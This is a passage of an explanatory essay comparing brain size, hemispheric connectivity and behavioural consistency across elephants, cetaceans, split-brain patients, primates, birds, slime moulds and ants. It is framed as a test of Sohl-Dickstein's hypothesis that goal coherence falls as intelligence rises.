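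There is also no direct evidence that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons compensate for long nerves. Delay grows gradually with body size, which would not obviously explain why the elephant's ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is about ten times the usual one. But the other species in the 2014 comparison were all far smaller, so it is hard to separate the effects of a trunk from those of a very large body. Counts from a rhinoceros or a hippopotamus, which are also very large but have no trunk, would be a better test.

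### Unified control with late signals

A stumbling elephant cannot wait for its brain to work out each correction. The muscles and tendons of the leg resist first, and the spinal reflex follows. The brain has to do much of its part beforehand, by setting the speed and gait, adjusting the strength of reflexes, and preparing for what is likely to happen next. The leg and the rest of the body can then act compatibly during the first part of the stumble without exchanging messages.

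For elephants, this account is an inference from measured delays and from experiments on other animals. *Visual feedback influences the consistency of the locomotor pattern in Asian elephants* notes that earlier research on elephant movement had not examined how the nervous system controls gait or responds to disturbances. It compared elephants walking with and without vision and found that vision affects how consistent their steps are. Vision could help an elephant prepare for the ground ahead, but the experiment does not show how much of that preparation happens in the cerebellum, or how an elephant recovers when the ground is not what it expected.

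## Whales and dolphins: two weakly connected hemispheres

Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) have very large brains, but an unusually thin bundle of fibres joins the two hemispheres. One hemisphere can sleep while the other stays awake. A dolphin still swims, breathes and hunts as one animal, so cetaceans are a useful test of how much connection the halves of a brain need to act together.

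### A thin cortex and a small callosum

The sperm whale has the largest brain of any animal, at up to 9.2 kilograms. The neocortex is most of the cerebral cortex in mammals. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it makes up about 72 percent of the brain in most toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins. In humans, it makes up 75 to 84 percent.

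Many dolphins have much smaller brains. In *Anatomical and volumetric description of the guiana dolphin (Sotalia guianensis) brain*, Avelino-de-Souza, Mynssen and colleagues (2024) scanned the brain of a Guiana dolphin that had stranded in Brazil. The brain weighed 716 grams, about half as much as a human brain. Its cortex was 2.26 millimetres thick on average, hardly thicker than that of an agouti, a rodent with a far smaller brain. Earlier studies give about 2 millimetres for some larger dolphins. The Guiana dolphin's cortex is also heavily folded, and its total surface is 3.08 times its exposed surface. Earlier studies found an average ratio of 5.43 for cetaceans, although their methods differed. Larger brains are more folded among primates and carnivores, but not among cetaceans.

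The Guiana dolphin's corpus callosum had a cross-section of 1.132 square centimetres. Its cortical area, estimated from the volume and thickness of the gray matter, was about 1,400 square centimetres, or roughly 1,250 for each square centimetre of callosum. Ardesch and colleagues found a ratio of 211 in humans. The two teams measured surface area differently, so the comparison is rough, but the dolphin clearly has several times as much cortex per unit of callosum.

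Cetaceans generally have a smaller callosum than other mammals with the same brain mass. This is already true of small dolphins, and in larger species the callosum is only slightly smaller relative to the brain. Across cetaceans, the square root of callosal area scales as the cube root of brain mass raised to the power 0.946. Both roots behave like lengths, so an exponent of 1 would mean constant proportions.

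### Three billion neurons or 37 billion

Estimates of the number of neurons in a cetacean's cortex differ by a factor of four for one species and perhaps ten for another. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) gives the highest estimate, based on ten long-finned pilot whales, large members of the dolphin family, from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Their brains weighed 3.1 to 4.6 kilograms and had an estimated average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human figure from the same method.

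That method is stereology, in which researchers count cells in tiny, evenly spaced samples of intact tissue and scale up the result. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale. At the density they report, those neurons came from about 0.006 cubic millimetres of tissue, and each counted neuron represents nearly 190 million in the final estimate.

Scaling rules from the whales' land-living relatives predict only about 3 billion neurons for a pilot whale's cortex. Nobody has counted pilot whale neurons with a second method, but researchers have used two methods on the minke whale. Stereology gave 12.8 billion cortical neurons, whereas *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports 3.2 billion from a count of loose nuclei in dissolved tissue. The paper attributes the difference to undersampling in the stereology study, where the team counted at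 most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per sample on average.

Undersampling cannot easily explain a fourfold difference. An estimate from a random sample of 200 neurons is typically off by about 7 percent in either direction. The estimates would be consistently too high only if the samples fell too often on dense tissue. In the minke whale, even the densest block of cortex had less than twice the average density, although the layers within a block vary more.

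Uneven layers have also distorted published neuron densities for dolphins. The minke paper criticises these figures because they give every cortical layer equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick and sparse. The data in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* confirm the equal weighting. For one region of a bottlenose dolphin's cortex, the reported mean of 14,782 is the plain average of six layers whose densities range from 4,690 to 35,224.

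The lower count may also have a weakness, because the method counts any neuron its stain misses as another type of cell. The paper defends the method by noting that its total for those other cells, 133 billion, fits the earlier stereological count of supporting cells. But that match could not reveal an error large enough to close the gap, since the 9.6 billion missed neurons would make up only 7 percent of the total. An older direct count in the fin whale found nearly three times the minke's density.

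The lower figure is more likely, because the researchers processed an entire half of the brain and the result matches the trend in related animals. But it comes from one whale, and one of the researchers co-invented the counting method. The dispute also affects how small the callosum is relative to the number of neurons. If a whale has a fifth as many cortical neurons as a person, a small callosum might still provide a similar number of fibres per neuron, but if it has twice as many, it has far fewer fibres per neuron than a person does.

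The minke count also bears on the elephant's unusual cerebellum. The whale had 17 cerebellar neurons for each cortical neuron, about four times the usual ratio. Whales have no trunk, so a trunk cannot be the only reason for a high ratio. The paper suggests that very low-frequency communication might be responsible, which Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had considered a less likely explanation for elephants.

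### Uneven tracts in one dolphin

Ringo and colleagues predicted that large brains would have more specialised hemispheres. Wright, Theilmann and colleagues (2017) looked for anatomical signs of this in *Diffusion tractography reveals pervasive asymmetry of cerebral white matter tracts*. They used diffusion MRI on the brain of a 27-year-old male bottlenose dolphin. The brain weighed 2,093 grams and had been in formalin for about six years.

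The researchers reconstructed eight tracts and compared the left and right sides of six of them. Their index of asymmetry is

(L − R)/(L + R),

where L and R are the same measurement on the left and right. It ranges from −1, if the tract exists only on the right, to 1, if it exists only on the left. Values between −0.1 and 0.1 counted as symmetrical.

Three of the six tracts were larger by volume on the left, and one, the arcuate fasciculus, was larger on the right. The other two were symmetrical overall, but one of them, the superior longitudinal fasciculus, has three parts, one of which was larger on the left and another on the right. The differences between the sides were mostly greater by number of traced fibres than by volume. The right side had 79 percent of the traced fibres in the arcuate fasciculus (an index of −0.58), and the left side had 94 percent of those in one part of the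 superior longitudinal fasciculus (an index of 0.88).

A tract can look lopsided because the software failed to follow it on one side. Uneven tissue preservation is a less likely explanation, since water moved similarly in the tracts on both sides. One researcher marked the starting regions for every tract three times, which tests whether that person was consistent but not whether another anatomist would mark the same regions. The scan also cannot distinguish a tract with more axons from one with thicker axons.

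The main difficulty is that the prediction concerns a trend with brain size, which a single brain cannot show. Wright and colleagues note that humans and chimpanzees also have more tracts that are larger on the left than on the right, and a chimpanzee's brain is much smaller than a dolphin's. The Guiana dolphin had 107 cubic centimetres of white matter on the right and 92 on the left, an index of −0.07. This counts as symmetrical, and the small difference is in the opposite direction from most of the bottlenose dolphin's tracts. A better test would compare the same tracts in many cetaceans, from small porpoises to large whales.

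Behaviour provides stronger evidence that dolphins use their two sides differently. They make sounds with two pairs of "phonic lips" in the nasal passages, and the pairs can work independently and at the same time. Bottlenose dolphins and false killer whales prefer the right pair for echolocation clicks and the left pair for the whistles they use to communicate. The dolphin in the scan had shown this preference when alive. Many whales and dolphins also favour the right side when they chase fish or roll to feed.

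Wright and colleagues tentatively link the whistles to the dolphin's large right arcuate fasciculus, because in humans this tract connects areas involved in language. The link depends on the tract joining similar areas in dolphins, which nobody has shown. Preferences for one side occur throughout the vertebrates, so they are not specific to large brains.

### Sleep in one hemisphere at a time

In deep sleep, large groups of cortical neurons fall silent and become active again together. Electrodes record this as slow waves of up to four cycles per second. In most mammals these waves appear in both hemispheres, but a dolphin can have them in one hemisphere while the other shows the faster, smaller waves of an awake brain. Cirelli and Tononi (2008), in *Is Sleep Essential?*, describe slow waves on the same side in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a drop in energy use on that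 side only. The drop extends to a cluster of brainstem cells that normally helps keep an animal awake.

Each hemisphere also seems to have its own need for sleep. In one experiment, researchers deprived a single hemisphere of sleep nine times, and each time that hemisphere slept longer afterwards.

During this kind of sleep, dolphins often swim slowly in circles and keep surfacing for air. The awake hemisphere can presumably watch for danger and decide when to surface. It probably does not have to produce every movement, because in mammals, circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord generate the basic rhythms of breathing and much of locomotion. These circuits serve both sides of the body, which would help explain how a dolphin can beat its tail evenly while half its cortex is asleep.

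The animal as a whole is less alert in this state. Cirelli and Tononi cite brief reports that circling dolphins respond less or not at all to stimuli. In a five-day vigilance test, two trained dolphins responded more slowly at night than by day, and on the last night one of them ignored every signal for four hours.

Losing the callosum does not make people's hemispheres sleep separately, which suggests that a small callosum alone does not explain why those of whales and dolphins can. In *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, Avvenuti, Handjaras and colleagues (2020) recorded the sleep of five people whose callosum surgeons had cut completely to treat epilepsy. Slow waves still crossed between the hemispheres, though less often than in healthy people, and the surgery did not change how readily each hemisphere produced them. People born without a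 callosum also sleep with both hemispheres together, as do opossums, which are marsupials and so have no callosum.

The brainstem seems to matter more. *Mammalian Sleep Dynamics* (Phillips, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment in which researchers split cats' brainstems down the middle. Afterwards, the cats could have both hemispheres asleep, either one asleep alone, or both awake. The same operation did not produce one-sided sleep in monkeys, so the connections that synchronize the hemispheres may differ between species.

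Fur seals provide evidence that does not depend on surgery. They sleep with both hemispheres on land and with one at a time in water, although their callosum is the same in both places. Phillips and colleagues reproduced this change in a computer model. Each side of the model has a group of cells that promotes sleep and another that promotes waking, and each group suppresses the other. They added a connection through which the sleep-promoting cells on one side suppress those on the other. When this connection was weak, both sides slept together. Strengthening it somewhat more than 2.4-fold was enough to make them take turns.

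The model shows that a seal could change how it sleeps without any change in its wiring, but it doesn't show that seals or dolphins have this connection. When Phillips and colleagues wrote, anatomists had traced inputs to the sleep-promoting cells only in animals that sleep with both hemispheres at once, and most of those inputs came from the same side of the brain.

### Why the callosum might be small

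Brain size cannot be the main cause of the small corpus callosum in whales and dolphins, because the Guiana dolphin's is unusually small even though its brain is half the size of a human's. This counts against signal delay as the main explanation, since delay would give a large brain less reason to maintain fibres between its hemispheres.

A second explanation is ancestry. If an early cetacean evolved a small callosum, its descendants could have inherited it regardless of brain size, which would account for the nearly constant proportions across living species. Measuring more of these species would then still provide evidence of only one evolutionary change. Ancestry also does not explain why that change happened.

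Cetaceans have to surface to breathe and may need to watch for predators at any hour, so sleeping with one hemisphere at a time would be valuable. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dolphins evolved a narrow callosum, along with other changes that made such sleep possible, because it reduces the influence of one hemisphere on the other. Even if a small callosum isn't enough to cause one-sided sleep, it could make it easier. Fur seals would be a good test, since they also sleep this way in water but belong to a different branch of mammals. If their callosum is of ordinary size, one-sided sleep doesn't require a small one.

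The callosum may also be small because dolphins have fewer long fibres in general. Wright and colleagues report that white matter in dolphins and their close relatives grows only in proportion to brain size, whereas in other mammals it grows faster. This wider pattern would still need an explanation.

These explanations are compatible, and a small callosum inherited from an ancestor that slept one hemisphere at a time would fit most of the evidence. If dolphins inherited theirs this way, its small size is little evidence of what happens to large brains in general.

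### What divides when surgeons cut the callosum

Each hemisphere receives touch from the opposite hand and visual input from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If a patient whose callosum has been cut holds a comb in the left hand with their eyes closed, the right hemisphere can recognise it, but the patient cannot say what it is. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) quotes the psychologist Michael Miller, who says that such a patient will still run the comb through their hair when told to use the object.

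Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, BT, who still had about one centimetre of it at the back. The table gives the number of correct answers on four tests. Each test had one version that a single hemisphere could manage alone and another that normally requires both.

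| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name number of fingers seen on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Name number of fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show where a touch was, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show where a touch was, other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name object in right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
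| Name object in left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Spoken command, right hand | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Spoken command, left hand | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 3 |

TJ had only one attempt at naming an object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it. With the same hand, she made only four of 12 gestures on spoken command but copied all nine that the experimenter demonstrated, so the hand itself worked well.

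BT's results surprised the researchers, who had expected him to fail the tests of touch and language because the back of the callosum mainly connects visual areas. A related study by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), used brain imaging to see whether activity in the two hemispheres still rose and fell together. It did in patients who had part of the callosum left, even if only one centimetre remained, whereas complete cuts disrupted the pattern widely. Miller told Fernandez that there were signs of "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back, as if signals were detouring through the surviving fibres.

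One centimetre may not always be enough, since other patients with a similar remnant had lost some functions when tested within months of surgery. BT was tested about six years after his operation, so his brain may have had time to reorganise, but nobody tested him soon after surgery. The three patients with complete cuts had had less time, between six months and three years. The tests were also short and easy, and they did not measure how much information could cross or how quickly.

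### How weakly connected halves can act together

After a complete cut, perception divides but behaviour often does not. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, concludes that the surgery breaks up many functions, from perception to attention, but that the control of action seems to remain unified. Researchers disagree about why. One group reported that patients without a callosum could respond with either hand to something on either side. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity in their patients and suspect that the earlier result came from cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up clues from what the other makes the body do.

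Signals can also travel between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who could still match shapes across the two halves of the visual field four decades after surgery. Activity in some matching regions of the two hemispheres also remained coordinated, possibly through a loop involving the brainstem and cerebellum. Bekir and colleagues' patients all had intact pathways below the cortex, yet those with complete cuts failed to transfer simple touch information between the hemispheres. Deeper routes may carry only some kinds of information, or may need many years to adapt.

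The precautions in these experiments show how much the body and the surroundings normally help to coordinate the two hemispheres. Patients had to stare at the experimenter's nose, because a glance to the side would have shown the fingers to both hemispheres. When they handled objects, a towel muffled any sound that might identify them. Outside the laboratory, a patient can look around and hear what each hand is doing. The hemispheres also share a brainstem that regulates waking and breathing, and a bloodstream that carries the same hormones to both. They can therefore often produce compatible actions without exchanging detailed information. In the terms defined at the start, control can stay unified despite a serious loss of integration.

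Dolphins have the same shared resources, and their hemispheres are less isolated than those of a patient whose callosum has been completely cut. If BT's remnant is about as thick as it is long, its cross-section is roughly one square centimetre, close to that of the Guiana dolphin's entire callosum. The fibres may differ in number and thickness, so the two may not have the same capacity. A dolphin also grows up with a small callosum, so people born without a callosum are a closer comparison than surgical patients. These people often show none of the usual signs of disconnection, probably because their brains develop other ways to share information.

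A dolphin's hemispheres have even less to coordinate when one is asleep. The sleeping hemisphere is unlikely to start a competing action, so the awake one can guide the animal without first coordinating with it.

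## Do larger-brained animals act less consistently?

A dolphin's two hemispheres can guide one body at any moment, but that does not show how stable its goals are over months or years. Sohl-Dickstein based his view that goal coherence falls as intelligence rises partly on a survey of people's opinions. Experiments on animals can test whether those opinions match how the animals behave.

### A survey of scientists

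Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 volunteers who had a doctorate or were working towards one, and who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists totalling 60 non-human organisms, well-known people, human institutions and well-known AI models. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

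When he averaged the rankings, higher intelligence went with lower coherence in every category. The categories did not follow a single trend, though, since AI models ranked far lower in coherence than living creatures judged similarly intelligent. Comparisons between categories are shaky because the raters had no agreed way to compare, for example, a company with a crow. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, reasoning that organisations are made up of humans.

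The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence. The downward trend was still larger than the statistical error in the averages. But the question's wording mixed different meanings of coherence, so the raters may have interpreted it differently. Sohl-Dickstein himself calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

### Why clever behaviour can look incoherent

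Sohl-Dickstein also raises the objection to his own result that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions. A crow that buries food, digs it up and reburies it elsewhere looks indecisive to anyone who has not noticed another crow watching. A sea anemone does so few things that it has little opportunity to act inconsistently.

The choice of entries could also have produced part of the trend. If AI models become well known either for being very capable or for doing one job very reliably, a list of well-known models will leave out those that are neither. The less capable models on the list will then mostly be reliable ones, so capability and coherence will look opposed even if they are unrelated in AI models generally. The same could apply to well-known people. The objection is weaker for animals, because an organism such as a sea anemone can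 be included for diversity without being impressive.

The survey also asked about intelligence, not brain size. Those are different things, as some small-brained birds show.

### Stopping an impulse

Behavioural experiments don't rely on opinion, but they measure several different abilities. A dog that leaves a biscuit on the floor until its owner nods has inhibited an impulse. If it prefers liver to cheese whatever else is in the bowl, it chooses consistently. It could do both without having any long-term goal, such as keeping its place in a group for years.

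MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran the largest comparison of impulse control, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent one. The animal passes if it still goes round to an opening, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal gets used to finding food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it goes back to A.

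Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to the body, and great apes did best. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to 25 birds from three more species. The table combines their results with those of the ten best species from the earlier study.

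| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct first attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95.0% |
| Gray wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Domestic dog | 87.0 | 79.1% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
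| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

A jackdaw scored higher than a gorilla, whose brain has 94 times the volume. The table lists only the top scorers, so it can't show the overall trend, and scores near 100 percent can't distinguish a good species from a better one. Among birds, species with larger brains still tended to score higher. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons might explain the similar scores of crows and apes better than brain volume does.

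Experience also explains some of the scores. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about transparent surfaces. The ravens, crows and jackdaws, which had known such surfaces since they were young, did not improve. Scores also depend on the equipment. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats can also match the apes, but that they score lower when the cylinder is smaller. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small-brained songbird also does well. Parrots did badly despite their skill at other tasks, and Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, left open whether the parrots or the task explained the low scores.

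The A-not-B task has its own problems. Each animal had only one trial, and a search under the middle of the three containers counted as a failure of inhibition, although the animal had never formed a habit of looking there. New Caledonian crows also do better on the task if they have first learned to follow a human hand, a skill that has little to do with impulse control. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore chose not to repeat the task.

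Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, trust the A-not-B task more than the cylinder task. They reanalysed several published datasets and concluded that "inhibition" tasks do not measure a single ability. In their view, A-not-B belongs with tests of whether an animal will wait for a larger reward, whereas the cylinder task tests whether it understands physical causes. Monkeys and apes were the only group to do reliably better than chance on A-not-B, and their performance was linked to brain size, which was not the case among other mammals.

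Some of these findings rest on very few species. The analysis that sorted the tasks into two kinds used seven, and the comparisons between studies used four to seven, too few to establish that two tasks are unrelated. The experiments included only one elephant species, so they cannot show whether the trend holds for much larger brains. Dunbar and Shultz suggest testing dolphins, which live in close social groups and might also pass.

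Despite the disagreements, none of these results fits the prediction that larger brains make behaviour less controlled. Where brain size makes a difference, among monkeys and apes or among birds, the larger-brained species are better at stopping an impulse. This is only indirect evidence about goals, because animals need impulse control to pursue any goal well but may still want different things from one day to the next when they have it.

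### How to test whether choices are consistent

If an animal ranks its options on one fixed scale, its choices should be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Its choices should also show independence from irrelevant alternatives, so adding an inferior option C should not change its preference between A and B. A related rule, regularity, holds that adding an option should never make the animal choose an existing option more often.

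Circular preferences can come from a sensible habit. Suppose a bee chooses between pairs of artificial flowers from a series, A to D, in which each flower is longer than the last and contains stronger sugar water. Neighbouring flowers in the series differ so little in sugar that the bee goes by length and takes the shorter one. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. But the difference in sugar between A and D is too large to ignore, so it prefers D to A. No single ranking fits these choices. If each swap took a little effort, the bee would still go from D to C to B to A and back to D, using up effort to end where it started. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that honeybee workers do make intransitive choices among flowers that vary in this way.

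A decoy tests the other two rules. Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman on *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that spreads over its food and that light damages. The researchers offered it a dark patch with 3 percent oatmeal and a brightly lit patch with 5 percent, and it moved to each about equally often. They then added a decoy, a dark patch with 1 percent oatmeal. The decoy is clearly worse than the 3 percent patch, which is also dark and has more food, but it is not clearly worse than the lit patch, which has more food but is more dangerous.

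The slime mould rarely chose the decoy. But with the decoy present, about 80 percent went to the 3 percent patch and 20 percent to the lit one, even though neither patch had changed. The ratio between the two shifted from 1:1 to 4:1, which violates independence. The 3 percent patch also gained 30 percentage points when the decoy was added, which violates regularity.

### Inconsistent choices with and without a brain

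An organism doesn't need a complex brain to choose inconsistently. Slime moulds do so without any neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports violations of transitivity, independence and regularity that arise within single sensory neurons. Decoy options also change the choices of honeybees and hummingbirds.

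Starlings were somewhat more consistent. Bateson (2002) let them choose among feeders that differed in how predictable the number of food pellets was. The birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when a third feeder was present.

In people, decoys have shifted choices about purchases, elections, medical questions and partners. In one well-known example, an online magazine subscription costs 59 dollars and a combined print and online subscription costs 125. If the publisher adds a print-only subscription, also at 125 dollars, more people choose the combined one. People can also have circular preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of a classic lottery experiment and find that many people break transitivity in predictable ways.

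Earlier experiments on other primates gave mixed results, which Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*. The table also includes their own results.

| Animals | Number | What they chose between | Options matched to each animal's preferences first? | Did decoys shift choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 7 | Shapes of different size | Not applicable | Yes |
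| Capuchin monkeys | 7 | Foods | No | No |
| Rhesus macaques | 7 | Computer tasks | No | No |
| Great apes | 32 | Foods | No | No |
| Capuchin monkeys | 13 | Foods | Yes | Yes |
| Capuchin monkeys | 14 | Foods | Yes | Yes, in both directions |
| Capuchin monkeys | 12 | Foods | Yes | Yes |

The fourth column explains most of the conflict. Decoys have little effect on people who already have a strong preference, and presumably the same is true of monkeys. If an ape likes grapes far more than carrots, a third food is unlikely to change its choice. Marini and colleagues therefore found the amounts at which each monkey was nearly indifferent between two foods before adding a decoy. Every food experiment that took this step found an effect, and none of the others did.

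According to *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)*, the first macaque experiment tested perception rather than preference. The animals had to pick the larger of two rectangles, one upright and one on its side. A smaller decoy in the same orientation as the correct answer improved their performance, and one in the orientation of the wrong answer made it worse. Decoys can thus affect how an animal sees the options, before values or goals are involved.

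If the result for great apes held up, the largest-brained animals in the table would be the most consistent. But nobody has yet matched the options to each ape's preferences, so the apes may have been consistent only because they clearly preferred some of the options. The comparison between monkeys and people has a similar weakness. People read prices and descriptions, while a monkey sees food on a tray, and the size of the effect depends on how close the options are in value. We have no common scale for comparing the consistency of humans and capuchins.

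Capuchins show that impulse control and consistent choice are separate. They scored 96 percent on the cylinder task, which tests impulse control, but adding a decoy they had little reason to take could change which food they chose.

### Ant colonies and lone ants

Researchers can test a single ant and a whole colony on the same choice, which avoids most of the differences involved in comparing species. *Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities. When a nest breaks, scouts search for a new one and recruit others to the sites they like, until the colony moves.

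Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Stephen Pratt and Susan Edwards offered 26 ant colonies a choice between two artificial nests. One was dark, which the ants like, but had a large entrance that is hard to defend. The other was bright but had a small entrance. The colonies split about equally. Pratt and Edwards then added decoys, such as a nest similar to the bright one but even brighter, and the colonies' preferences did not change.

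*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) gave the same kind of choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests depending on which decoy they had experienced, but the colonies did not. An ant's brain is the same size in both cases, so the difference must come from how the colony combines what its members know.

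A lone ant has to visit both nests and compare them, whereas a scout in a colony usually knows only one and recruits more strongly if it is good. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by measuring how long decisions took. If an animal compares its options directly, two options should take longer than one. If it evaluates them separately and takes whichever first reaches a threshold, two options should take less time. For example, if a nest offered alone is accepted after either 60 or 120 minutes, with equal chances, the average is 90 minutes. With two such nests evaluated independently, both take 120 minutes only a quarter of the time, so the average time to the first acceptance falls to 75 minutes.

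Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time. Colonies were no more accurate than lone ants in this experiment, choosing the poorer nest in about 18 percent of the two-nest trials, compared with about 16 percent for lone ants. Colonies are more accurate when there are more options. With four good and four poor nests, lone ants choose more randomly, while colonies do as well as they do with two nests.

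Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that testing ants alone is unnatural, since a worker rarely makes such a decision by itself. Colonies also do not always outperform individuals. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) cites an experiment in which colonies did better than individuals on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one.

Spreading a decision over many parts does not guarantee consistency either. A slime mould is a single cell, but Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes it as a mass of tiny units that contract and expand, each responding to its surroundings and pulling its neighbours into its own rhythm. These units decide collectively, yet decoys still sway the slime mould's choices. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* draws the same contrast between slime moulds and ants, and treats positive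 feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support, as the key mechanism in collective decisions. The difference may arise because the slime mould's units are physically joined, so food in one place immediately affects the flow everywhere else, whereas an ant scout can judge one nest without knowing about the others.

If that is right, more integration does not always make choices more consistent. The colony does well partly because most of its members lack information that would mislead them. The colony is also larger than a single ant and, in this respect, more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether decision-making rules might similarly let human organisations pursue more coherent goals than the people in them do.

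### When an inconsistent choice serves a consistent goal

Some apparent violations of rationality disappear once the observer knows more about the animal. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them through repeated experience, which changes the animal. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that this can make a consistent animal look irrational. Suppose one starling trains with two good feeders and another with the same two plus a poor one. The second may eat less during training and be hungrier at the test. If the two birds then choose differently, the reason could be hunger rather than inconsistent preferences.

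Learning can have a similar effect. Foraging workers of the wasp *Vespula germanica* at first chose mainly by the quantity of food and later mainly by its location. Their choices violate transitivity when pooled, but the change over time could also mean that the wasps came to rely on places they knew.

An animal may even break the rules because it is pursuing its goal well. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and independence. This can happen because the options in front of the animal also indicate what it will find next. For example, a bird might have to choose between a small meal it can eat at once and a larger one that takes a long time to open. If food is scarce, the larger meal is worth the time. If a third item in view suggests that food is plentiful,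 the bird should take the quick meal and move on. An item the bird never eats has reversed its preference between the two meals, but its goal is still to get food at the highest possible rate.

*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, shows a related effect in people. When random brain activity corrupts decisions, a process that produces some intransitive (circular) preferences can be more accurate and earn more reward than one that produces none.

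These explanations make the choice tests hard to use as measures of goal coherence. A violation proves that the animal did not follow one fixed ranking of the options as the experimenter defined them, but its goals may have stayed the same. The problem is probably worse for large-brained animals, which can infer more from a change in the available options and have more reasons to care about it.

### Waiting, and goals that last for years

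Tests of waiting come somewhat closer to long-term goals. In one common version, an animal chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, and the researcher increases the delay until the animal no longer prefers to wait. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, great apes, crows and parrots do particularly well at these tests. Dunbar and Shultz argue that primates with larger brains tend to show more of this self-control, but note that cuttlefish also do well at waiting tasks.

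Dunbar and Shultz think self-control evolved to hold groups together. A monkey that keeps eating when the others have stopped to rest may lose its group. They found that primates that score better on A-not-B and waiting tasks tend to live in larger groups and travel farther each day, but found no such link with diet. They also cite experiments in which a male hamadryas baboon held back from challenging a rival for a female who was clearly interested in that rival, even when he knew he could win. If this account is right, larger-brained monkeys and apes are better at giving up something now for the sake of a lasting relationship, which is the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts.

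The evidence is still a correlation across 7 to 18 species, depending on the dataset, and the species are related to one another. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for this relatedness in their main analyses, because earlier work had found that doing so made no difference. Waiting for a larger piece of food is also a single choice, so it can't show whether an animal would keep to the same aim after a drought, an injury or a change of leader.

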